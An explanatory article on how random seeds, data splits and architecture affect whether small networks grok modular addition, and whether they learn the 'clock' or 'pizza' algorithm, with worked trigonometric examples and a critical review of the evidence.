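# How random seeds and training settings affect the algorithm a small network learns and when it groks

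## Modular addition, grokking and what a random seed changes

In modular addition, the sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clock arithmetic is addition modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Modular addition has become a standard test case for a puzzle about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) rather than from hand-written rules. A small network trained on part of the addition table soon gets that part right but most of the rest wrong. Much later, often after thousands more training steps, it gets the rest right too. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

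Some networks take ten times as long as others to generalize, and some never do. Even two networks with perfect accuracy can reach their answers by different internal computations. Often two such runs differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's initial weights.

### The task

With p = 5, the whole task is a table of 25 sums. Parentheses mark the pairs left out of training.

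| a + b | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | (1) | 2 | 3 | (4) |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | (3) | (4) | 0 |
| a = 2 | (2) | 3 | 4 | 0 | (1) |
| a = 3 | 3 | (4) | 0 | (1) | 2 |
| a = 4 | (4) | 0 | (1) | 2 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 25 pairs form the training set, a training fraction of 60 percent, and the other ten are used only for testing. Each training step measures how far the network's answers on the training pairs are from the right ones (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Real experiments use larger tables, such as p = 97 with 9,409 pairs and p = 113 with 12,769.

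The network receives the numbers as bare symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2. This makes the task a bit like filling in a Sudoku, a comparison Power, Burda and colleagues make in *Grokking* (2022), the first report of the phenomenon. A network can store the training pairs one at a time, as a lookup table would, or implement one rule that covers all p² cells of the addition table. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but only the rule also gives correct answers for the pairs left out of training.

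Researchers like the task because they know the right answer, can test a network on every possible input, and can train many networks quickly. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, ran 400,000 training steps in about ten minutes on a laptop graphics card. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 networks trained on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates (the size of each step) and 90 strengths of weight decay. A single run is poor evidence because the next seed may behave differently. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, reports only rates over several seeds, and describes three striking effects from single runs that disappeared when more seeds were tested.

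### The two usual networks

The simpler network is a multilayer perceptron. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use about the plainest version possible. Each symbol has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the network. The network adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the result to a layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of that list and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (Without ReLU or some other bend, the whole network would reduce to one big weighted sum.) Every neuron then contributes to p scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit wins. In symbols,

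$$\text{logits}(a,b)=\sum_{m}\xi_m\,\text{ReLU}\big(\theta_m\cdot(h_a+h_b)\big),$$

where h stands for an embedding, θ for the input weights of neuron m and ξ for its p output weights.

The other commonly used network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one that takes three symbols as input: a, b and an equals sign. Its attention layer moves information between positions. At the equals sign, it computes a weight for a and a weight for b, then mixes the two accordingly. Those weights depend on a and b, so attention can multiply one function of the inputs by another, which a ReLU layer cannot do directly. The attention layer is followed by 512 ReLU neurons and then the logits, much as in the perceptron. Zhong, Liu and colleagues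 (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, point out that a transformer with constant attention weights amounts to a perceptron.

Most of these experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, a weight loses about a thousandth of its size per step, so it halves in roughly 700 steps unless the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay. Weight decay therefore favours solutions that work with small weights.

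### Grokking and its timing

Manir and Rupa trained a perceptron with two hidden layers on addition modulo 97, using 20 percent of the pairs. The curve looks roughly like this (not to scale):

```
accuracy
100% |   ________________________________  training pairs
     |  |                        ________  unseen pairs
     |  |                       |
 20% |  |_______________________|
  0% +--+-----------------------+---------> training step
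      1,000                  33,000
        |<---- delay 32,000 --->|
```

Training accuracy reached 100 percent at step 1,000. Accuracy on unseen pairs did not pass 99 percent until step 33,000. The grokking time of this run is therefore 33,000 steps, and its grokking delay, the gap between these two points, is 32,000 steps.

The flat stretch at 20 percent is well above chance, which is about 1 percent with 97 possible answers, though Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. A more likely explanation is that their network adds the two embeddings, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are the same input to it. About a fifth of the unseen pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, and a network that has only memorized the training set gets those right.

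Papers define grokking and its timing differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) defines the grokking time as the point when accuracy on unseen pairs reaches 90 percent, while Ootani counts a run as grokked if it ever reaches 70 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the delay as a ratio, so the run above would have a delay of 33 instead of 32,000. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) uses "grokking time" for the gap between the two curves, which most other papers call the delay. When a run is said to "never" grok, it means only that the run did not grok within its training budget.

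The curve that made grokking famous is more extreme. Power and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training pairs in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest. They left out weight decay in that experiment to emphasize how late generalization can come. They also found that the delay rises steeply as the training fraction shrinks. On a harder table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent when the training fraction was around 25 to 30 percent. Over five points, that compounds to a factor of five to eight. The time to fit the training set changed much less, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise almost together, and there is little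 or no grokking.

### Numbers on a circle

In networks that have generalized, the embeddings often lie on circles. This helps because numbers placed around a circle, as on a clock face, can be added modulo p by adding their angles. The number t sits at an angle of t × 360/p degrees, which is 30 degrees per number for p = 12.

Neighbouring numbers don't have to sit next to each other, though. At frequency k, the number t sits at k times its clock-face angle, so counting from 0 up to p winds around the circle k times. With p = 12 and k = 5, each number sits 150 degrees beyond the one before it, and the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Adding the angles still gives the correct sum mod 12. For example, 10 sits at 1,500 degrees, which is the same as 60, and 3 sits at 450, which is the same as 90. These add up to 150 degrees, which is the position of 1, the sum of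 10 and 3 mod 12.

For p = 12, frequency 7 gives the mirror image of the frequency-5 circle, because a step of 210 degrees forward is the same as a step of 150 degrees backward. Frequencies k and p − k mirror each other in this way for any p, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, which is 11 for p = 23 and 56 for p = 113. When p is also prime, as it is in most of these experiments, each of these frequencies puts the p numbers at p different points on the circle. For p = 12, which is not prime, frequency 4 puts the twelve numbers at only three points.

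A trained network typically uses a few of the possible frequencies. The main transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It can determine the starting weights, which pairs are held out of training, and the order in which the rest are used. The order has no effect when every training step uses the whole training set (full-batch training), as in many of these studies.

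Papers that report results "over five seeds" may vary different things. Manir and Rupa keep one split for all experiments and train full batch, so their seed mainly changes the starting weights. In one set of five runs with their two-layer perceptron, four runs grokked at 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized after 400,000. Ootani starts every run from the same pretrained weights and uses the seed to change the split and the data order. Power and colleagues drew a new random split for each run. It is cleanest to use separate seeds for the split and the starting weights. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) does this, holding the split seed at 0 while varying the seed for the starting weights. So if one paper reports a large spread across seeds and another reports a small one, the results may not conflict.

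The train/test split alone can decide whether a network groks. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half the addition table for p = 97, but always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low in all ten seeds, even though the training set was as large as before and the other settings were unchanged. An ordinary random split keeps only about half of these mirror pairs together, so many unseen sums have their mirror image in the training set. Grokking gradually returned as the researchers lowered the share of mirror pairs kept together toward 70 percent.

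In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), two models had the same data, design and settings, and the order of the training examples alone determined whether generalization came late. Grokking also happens in full-batch training, so order cannot be the general explanation, and the paper does not claim that it is.

Even fixing every random seed may not determine whether a run groks. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers. The outcome changed in 49 runs, some from grokking to not grokking and others the reverse, with no detectable change in the overall grokking rate.

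### Three outcomes that vary separately

Training runs can differ in three distinct ways: whether the network memorizes or generalizes, which frequencies it uses, and how it combines the two inputs at each frequency.

Accuracy on unseen pairs shows only whether the network has generalized. Tian and colleagues divide outcomes more finely, using four categories from earlier work: comprehension, where training accuracy and accuracy on unseen pairs rise together; grokking; memorization, where only training accuracy rises; and confusion, where neither rises. He and colleagues train most of their networks on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs for testing generalization, but those networks still learn particular frequencies and a particular way of using them.

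The random seed can change which frequencies a network uses and when it generalizes, without changing its method. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer with five seeds. All five networks generalized, and by the researchers' analysis they all used the same method. The main run had five frequencies, while another had 40, 44 and 53, and a third had 2, 9, 19 and 31. All five networks had fitted the training set by about step 1,400, but they generalized at different times.

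The algorithm a network learns can also change. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add the two angles, an algorithm they call the clock, while others average the two points on the circle and read the answer from the direction of the midpoint, which they call the pizza. Both kinds of network score 100 percent on unseen pairs, so telling them apart requires examining the logits and how they respond to changes in the embeddings.

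## Two algorithms found inside individual networks: clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm by reverse-engineering a transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. Zhong and colleagues later found the pizza algorithm in a similar transformer with constant attention.

### The clock

Let w be the angle from one number to the next, which is k × 360/p degrees at frequency k. The number a then sits at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The clock has three steps:

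1. The embeddings place a and b on the circle.
2. The attention and ReLU layers multiply coordinates of the two points together to get the point for a + b.
3. The output weights compare this point with the point for each possible answer c.

Step 2 uses two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Step 3 uses a third:

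$$\text{logit}(c)=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)=\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

For addition mod 12 at frequency 1, w is 30 degrees. The number 8 is then at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, the point (−1, 0). For 8 + 6, the identities in step 2 give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees. This is the position of 2, the correct answer mod 12. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 240 + 180 = 420, which is 60 degrees past a full turn.

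Step 3 is easy for a network because the weights can store the constants cos(wc) and sin(wc), so each logit is a weighted sum. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b.

In principle one circle is enough, but when p is large the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than the best wrong answer's. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two logits rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 gets high logits at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but a negative one at frequency 52. The network adds logits from several frequencies because only the right answer gets 1 at all of them.

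### Evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue to the algorithm when they plotted the attention weights and the activity of individual neurons for every pair of inputs. Both rose and fell in regular waves. The network used five frequencies. Its embeddings contained only one other frequency of any real strength, and the later layers hardly used it.

The researchers then examined the weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55 percent. Each wave goes with one particular weighted sum of the neurons, and the clock predicts what that sum should be. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

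$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) has two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients are within about 2 percent of each other in size. For each of the ten sums, the predicted wave in a + b explains 93 to 98 percent of the variation.

A formula that fits well could still miss what matters to the network's answers, so the researchers also replaced parts of the network with their formula. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise that slightly hurts the network's performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 percent.

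The attention layer does some of the multiplication. It has four heads, which are separate attention mechanisms that run side by side. In one of them, the weight on a is close to

$$0.5+\alpha\,(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb))+\beta\,(\sin(wa)-\sin(wb))$$

at frequency 35, with constants α and β. The head multiplies this weight by a vector that itself varies with cos(wa) and sin(wa), then does the same for b. Its output therefore contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). A second head does this at frequency 52. In the remaining two heads, which share frequency 42, the varying parts of the attention weights cancel out, and together these heads merely amplify the embeddings.

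This leaves the ReLU layer to compute most of the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Nanda and colleagues showed that the layer's output contains these products, but not how the ReLU neurons compute them. So the evidence for what the network computes is stronger than the evidence for how it carries out step 2.

### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model A, which has constant attention, uses the pizza algorithm, while Model B, which has ordinary attention, uses the clock algorithm. (A later sentence in their paper swaps the two labels.) Both models trained on 80 percent of the addition table, which usually leaves little grokking delay, so they are evidence about what trained networks compute, not about when they grok.

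With constant attention, Model A cannot use attention to multiply. It gives both inputs the same weight, which amounts to averaging their two points. The pizza works with this average:

1. The embeddings place a and b on the circle, as in the clock.
2. The attention layer takes the midpoint between the two points.
3. The ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle.
4. The output weights compare the result with the point for each possible answer c.

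The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)\Big).$$

Its direction is half the angle the network needs, or half that angle plus 180 degrees if the factor in front is negative. Doubling solves both problems, since an extra 180 degrees becomes a full turn. The factor in front survives without its sign, and the logits are

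$$\text{logit}(c)=\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\cdot\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock's formula multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks as their points move apart.

For 8 + 6 mod 12, the points are at 240 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint is at 210 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The table shows every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 mod 12.

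| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 30° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 | none |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 7 + 7 | 210°, 210° | 210° | 1 | 60° |

All seven midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area closest to that line forms two thin slices on opposite sides of the circle, which is why the algorithm is called pizza.

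*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts averaging, which is linear in the embeddings, with the clock's angle sum, which needs products of them. The factor that depends on a − b is a by-product of averaging. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so they take this factor in the logits as the sign of a pizza, regardless of exactly what the neurons compute.

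### Absolute values instead of multiplication

Doubling an angle sounds as if it should also require multiplication, but absolute values are enough. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trick is the approximation

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t.$$

The two sides are never more than about 0.17 apart, and they change sign at the same angles. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly the first coordinate of the doubled point. Turning the axes by 45 degrees shows that the second coordinate is roughly (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

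For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). The two expressions equal 0.32 and 0.61, which are the coordinates of a point at about 63 degrees. The exact angle for the answer, 2, is 60 degrees, so 2 is still the nearest number on the circle.

Trained networks use more neurons and get a smoother result. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a two-hidden-layer perceptron that uses the pizza algorithm, and found 44 neurons that process one of its circles. Their combined output was very close to a pure wave at twice the midpoint's angle. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent without the second ReLU layer, so that layer did nothing useful.

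Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how so many neurons produce a clean result. They studied constant-attention transformers, also with p = 59. Each neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in one particular direction φ, and it favours answers near the angle 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

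$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}-\varphi\big)\big]\cos(wc-2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is how students first learn to find the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on all its inputs. That limit is much higher, at 48 to 70 percent, which they attribute to an incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

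### Evidence from Models A and B

Zhong and colleagues first tested how each logit responds to small changes in the embeddings. In the clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is, and vice versa, so the two gradients generally differ. The pizza uses only the average of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. The researchers measured the similarity of the two gradients on a scale where 100 percent means they point in the same direction. Model A scored 99.4 percent and Model B scored 33.4 percent.

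This result rules out the clock's multiplication in Model A but reveals little about which algorithm the model uses instead. Model A adds the two embeddings with equal weights before they reach any neuron, so its design almost guarantees similar gradients. They can differ only because one path carries b's embedding around the attention layer. Any other algorithm that such a network learned would pass the same test.

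The logits are more informative because the logit of the right answer depends on a − b in the pizza formula but not in the clock formula. In Model A, this logit was roughly the same for pairs with the same difference and changed with the difference. Model B showed no such pattern.

To compare the formulas in detail, the researchers kept one circle at a time and deleted the rest of the embedding, which they call circle isolation. They found the circles using principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each circle takes up two components. For each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance across all logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

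A perfect pizza would also give the clock formula a score close to 75 percent. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| has an average of 2/π and an average square of 1/2, so the best-fitting clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance in pure pizza logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found the same figure with artificial logits, and also found that the pizza formula explains 81 percent of a pure clock. A high score for one formula therefore means little without a score for the other. They suggest checking how much the fit improves when the pizza formula is added to the clock formula. For a pure pizza, the explained share rises by 19 percentage points.

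Model B did not match the clock perfectly either. After circle isolation, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network computes the angle sum almost exactly, but that the last step becomes uneven when the other circles are missing.

### Opposite points and how circles correct one another

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For 8 + 2 mod 12, the points are at 240 and 60 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre has no direction, so all twelve logits are zero. The same happens for 9 + 3 and 7 + 1, even though the answers are 0 and 8 rather than 10. The clock algorithm still gives the right answer for 8 + 2 because it adds the angles, and 240 + 60 = 300 degrees is the position of 10.

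When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite each other, but some pairs nearly are. With p = 59, the midpoints closest to the centre are only 0.027 away from it, so a little noise can change the answer.

Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. Model A's main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When a and b differ by 26, their midpoint is 0.03 from the centre at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The model can use the last two circles to determine the answer.

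The accuracy figures fit this account. With only its largest circle, Model A got 32.8 percent of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. Model B got 100 percent right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues give a second figure for Model A's three main circles, 99.7 percent, and do not explain why it differs from the first. The two tests probably removed different parts of the embedding. The lower figure comes from keeping only six principal components. The higher one seems to come from deleting only three additional circles and keeping the small remainder of the embedding.

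These additional circles are what Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each main circle has one, at twice the main circle's frequency. Points that were opposite on the main circle coincide on the accompanying one, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. It also needs no doubling, because the average of 2wa and 2wb is already w(a + b). The accompanying pizza contributes

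$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cdot\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For 8 + 2 mod 12, doubling the frequency puts both numbers, and therefore their midpoint, at 120 degrees. The minus sign reverses this direction to 300 degrees, the position of 10 on the main circle. This gives the right answer for a pair that the main pizza could not handle.

When the two input numbers are close together, the accompanying pizza lowers the correct answer's logit, so it has to be weaker than the main one. The two combine well at a relative strength of about 0.42, which keeps the factor in front of the clock formula between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair of inputs, whereas in the main pizza alone it ranges from 0 to 1.

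In the finished Model A, this correction hardly affects accuracy. Deleting all three accompanying pizzas lowers accuracy from 100 to 99.7 percent, and on their own they reach only 16.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form early to compensate for the weak spots of the main ones, and that weight decay later shrinks them. In a constant-attention network stopped after 600 training steps, removing one accompanying pizza lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. This result agrees with the conjecture, but it comes from only one run.

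The correction has a much larger effect on the logits. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main pizza network, the clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance and the pizza formula 86 percent. The clock formula fits better because most neurons respond mainly to one frequency but also weakly to twice that frequency, and the weak response adds the same correction as an accompanying pizza. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. When the researchers fitted the formulas to just the part of the logits that comes from |x|, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula 85 percent.

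So a network can average its inputs and still produce logits that look like a clock's. The 99 percent that Zhong and colleagues report for the pizza formula comes from isolated circles, without the corrections from the other circles. They trained Model A with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01 for their networks. If weight decay shrinks the accompanying pizzas, the correction should be stronger in Yip and colleagues' networks, but neither group tested this directly.

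### From single networks to many

Models A and B show that both algorithms occur, but not how common each is or whether constant attention always leads to the pizza algorithm.

Yip and colleagues come closest to answering the second question, because they trained 151 constant-attention networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Of the 100, 78 also closely doubled the angle at all of their main frequencies. The account of the ReLU layer holds for most seeds, but a sizeable minority depart from it in some way.

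The evidence for the clock has a different weakness. Nanda and colleagues published before anyone had described the pizza, so they had no other formula to compare with theirs. Their 95 percent fit is too good for a pure pizza, which would reach about 81 percent, but it doesn't exclude a pizza with strong corrections, which can reach 98 percent. They have better evidence for two of the five frequencies, where they found attention heads performing multiplication, which a network that only averages its inputs cannot do.

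Some researchers doubt that the two algorithms are distinct. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines Model A and argues that, at a more abstract level, its neurons do the same thing as those of a clock network. A network's algorithm may also change during training. When Zhong and colleagues looked at earlier stages of a network with ordinary attention, they found a pizza-like pattern in its logits that gradually disappeared.

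## Surveys of trained networks: when clock, pizza or neither appears

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers on addition modulo 59, varying the amount of attention and the network size. They could not analyze every network by hand, so they sorted the networks using three scores that a computer can calculate for any trained network.

### Three scores for sorting networks

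Gradient symmetricity is the gradient test from Models A and B. Let Q stand for the logit of answer c when the inputs are a and b, and let E stand for an embedding. The score is

$$s=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. S is a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c, out of 205,379. A pizza scores close to 1 and a clock scores lower.

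Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. Let L be this logit for each pair of inputs, and sort the p² logits into p groups, one for each difference d. The score compares the spread within the groups to the spread of the whole table:

$$q=\frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}\,(L_{i,i+d}\mid i)}{\text{std}\,(L_{i,j}\mid i,j)}$$

In a pure pizza with p = 3 and frequency 1, the correct logit is 1 when a and b are equal and 0.5 when they differ. Each group then holds three identical logits, so q is 0. If the logit were instead 1 when the sum is 0 and 0.5 otherwise, each group would hold one 1 and two 0.5s, the same mix as the whole table, and q would be 1.

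Model A scores 0.17 and Model B scores 0.85. According to Zhong and colleagues, pizzas typically score from 0 to 0.4 and clocks from 0.4 to 1. A perfect clock has no score, because it gives every pair the same correct logit and both spreads are zero. In a real clock, q measures the small irregularities left in the logits, so a high value is weaker evidence for a clock than a low value is for a pizza.

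When the two scores conflict, distance irrelevance decides whether a network counts as a pizza. Gradient symmetricity serves only to rule out the clock. This gives four combinations:

| | Low distance irrelevance | High distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetricity near 1 | pizza | not a clock, but not clearly a pizza |
| Lower symmetricity | rare | clock |

Strong accompanying pizzas could put a network in the upper right cell. They remove much of the logits' dependence on a − b, but the network still averages its inputs, so its gradients with respect to the two inputs stay similar.

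The third score, circularity, tests whether the embeddings consist of clean waves. If v is the position of number j along the l-th principal component of the embeddings, then

$$c=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{l=1}^{4}\max_{k}\left(\frac{2}{p\sum_j v_{l,j}^2}\left|\sum_{j}v_{l,j}\,e^{2\pi i jk/p}\right|^2\right).$$

The score is the largest share of variation at any single frequency, averaged over the first four components. Models A and B both score about 99.8 percent, and Zhong and colleagues call a network circular if it scores at least 99.5 percent. This cut-off is so strict that a network with three perfect components fails if the other has only 97 percent of its variation at one frequency.

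### Attention rate and width

The attention rate α sets how much of the learned attention a network keeps. Ordinary attention gives the input a a weight m between 0 and 1. In the modified network, this weight becomes

$$\alpha m+(1-\alpha).$$

At α = 1 this is ordinary attention, and at α = 0 the weight is always 1. At α = 0.2 it can vary only between 0.8 and 1, which leaves attention little room to multiply one input by the other. (Lowering α also doubles the total weight on the two inputs, from 1 to 2. The experiments do not separate this side effect from the main one.)

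Zhong and colleagues ran three sweeps. The first used one-layer transformers of width 128, each with a random attention rate between 0 and 1. The second also varied the width at random, from 32 to 512. The third used transformers with two to four layers, all of width 128. Width is the embedding length, and each layer has four times as many ReLU neurons, so the networks in the second sweep had between 128 and 2,048 neurons.

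Each network trained for 20,000 steps on 80 percent of the table. Most reached 100 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. The researchers dropped the rest, so the sweeps show what successful networks compute but not how often training fails.

Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, clocks dominate above a certain attention rate and pizzas dominate below it. This boundary rises with width, so a wider network needs a higher attention rate to become a clock. On a plot of attention rate against width, the boundary is almost a straight line:

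```
attention
rate
  1 |  clock                      /
    |                        /
    |                   /
    |              /
    |         /            pizza
  0 |____/________________________
     narrow                   wide
```

(The sketch shows only the direction of the slope, not measured values.)

Zhong and colleagues fitted the boundary separately for each score using logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. The cut-offs were 98 percent for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. The distance irrelevance cut-off is looser than their typical range for pizzas, so a network that scores 0.5 counts as a pizza here but would be a clock by the typical range. Near an attention rate of zero, the network's design partly determines the symmetricity result, as it did for Model A, so distance irrelevance is more informative there.

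The transition also appeared in three variants of the experiment. One used GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU), one gave the two inputs separate embeddings, and one added an equals sign to the input.

### Why the boundary might rise with width

Zhong and colleagues attribute the boundary between clock and pizza to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. Attention performs the multiplication used by the clock, while the linear layers and ReLU compute the absolute values used by the pizza. In a wider network, the linear layers act on longer vectors but each attention weight is still a single number, which favors the pizza.

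They did not test this explanation directly. Increasing the width enlarges the embeddings, attention heads and ReLU layer at once, so the sweep can't show which of these moves the boundary. A better test would change only the number of neurons.

If the boundary between clocks and pizzas keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should sometimes become a pizza even with ordinary attention (an attention rate of 1). "The Clock and the Pizza" tested this at width 1,024 and found such a network "after several tries", with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. So ordinary attention does not guarantee a clock. The paper does not report the number of tries or what the other networks did, so we can't tell how often this happens.

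Their experiments with perceptrons suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Perceptrons have no attention, so by that explanation the linear layers should dominate completely and every network should be a pizza. Perceptrons that add the two embeddings were indeed fairly pizza-like, and an extra layer made them more so. But when a one-layer perceptron received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added, its distance irrelevance was generally very high. Giving the two inputs separate embeddings but still adding them made little difference. Whether a network adds the embeddings before the first ReLU therefore seems to matter a great deal, separately from the balance between attention and the linear layers.

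The concatenating perceptrons were also more likely to be non-circular. One that did have circles produced logits that were similar to a clock's but didn't quite match, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the difference.

### Possible hybrids

Because the scores change gradually across the boundary, Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* credits them with showing that both can coexist in one network, but their evidence does not establish this, because an intermediate score could also come from a single method that falls between the two or from a pizza with strong corrections. Telling these apart would require isolating each circle of an intermediate network and fitting both formulas to it, as Zhong and colleagues did with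 Model A.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed may combine the clock and pizza algorithms. Its attention heads multiply at only two of its five frequencies, so it could be using the pizza algorithm at the other three.

### Networks without clean circles

The boundary between clock and pizza describes only a minority of the networks that learned the task. Zhong and colleagues report these shares in an appendix:

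| Layers | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The main plots leave out roughly two-thirds of the one-layer networks, and the pattern is noisier when they are included. The shares pool networks with different attention rates and, for one-layer networks, different widths, so they don't show how common circular embeddings are in any particular design. Non-circular embeddings did appear at low attention rates, though, and were more common in deeper networks.

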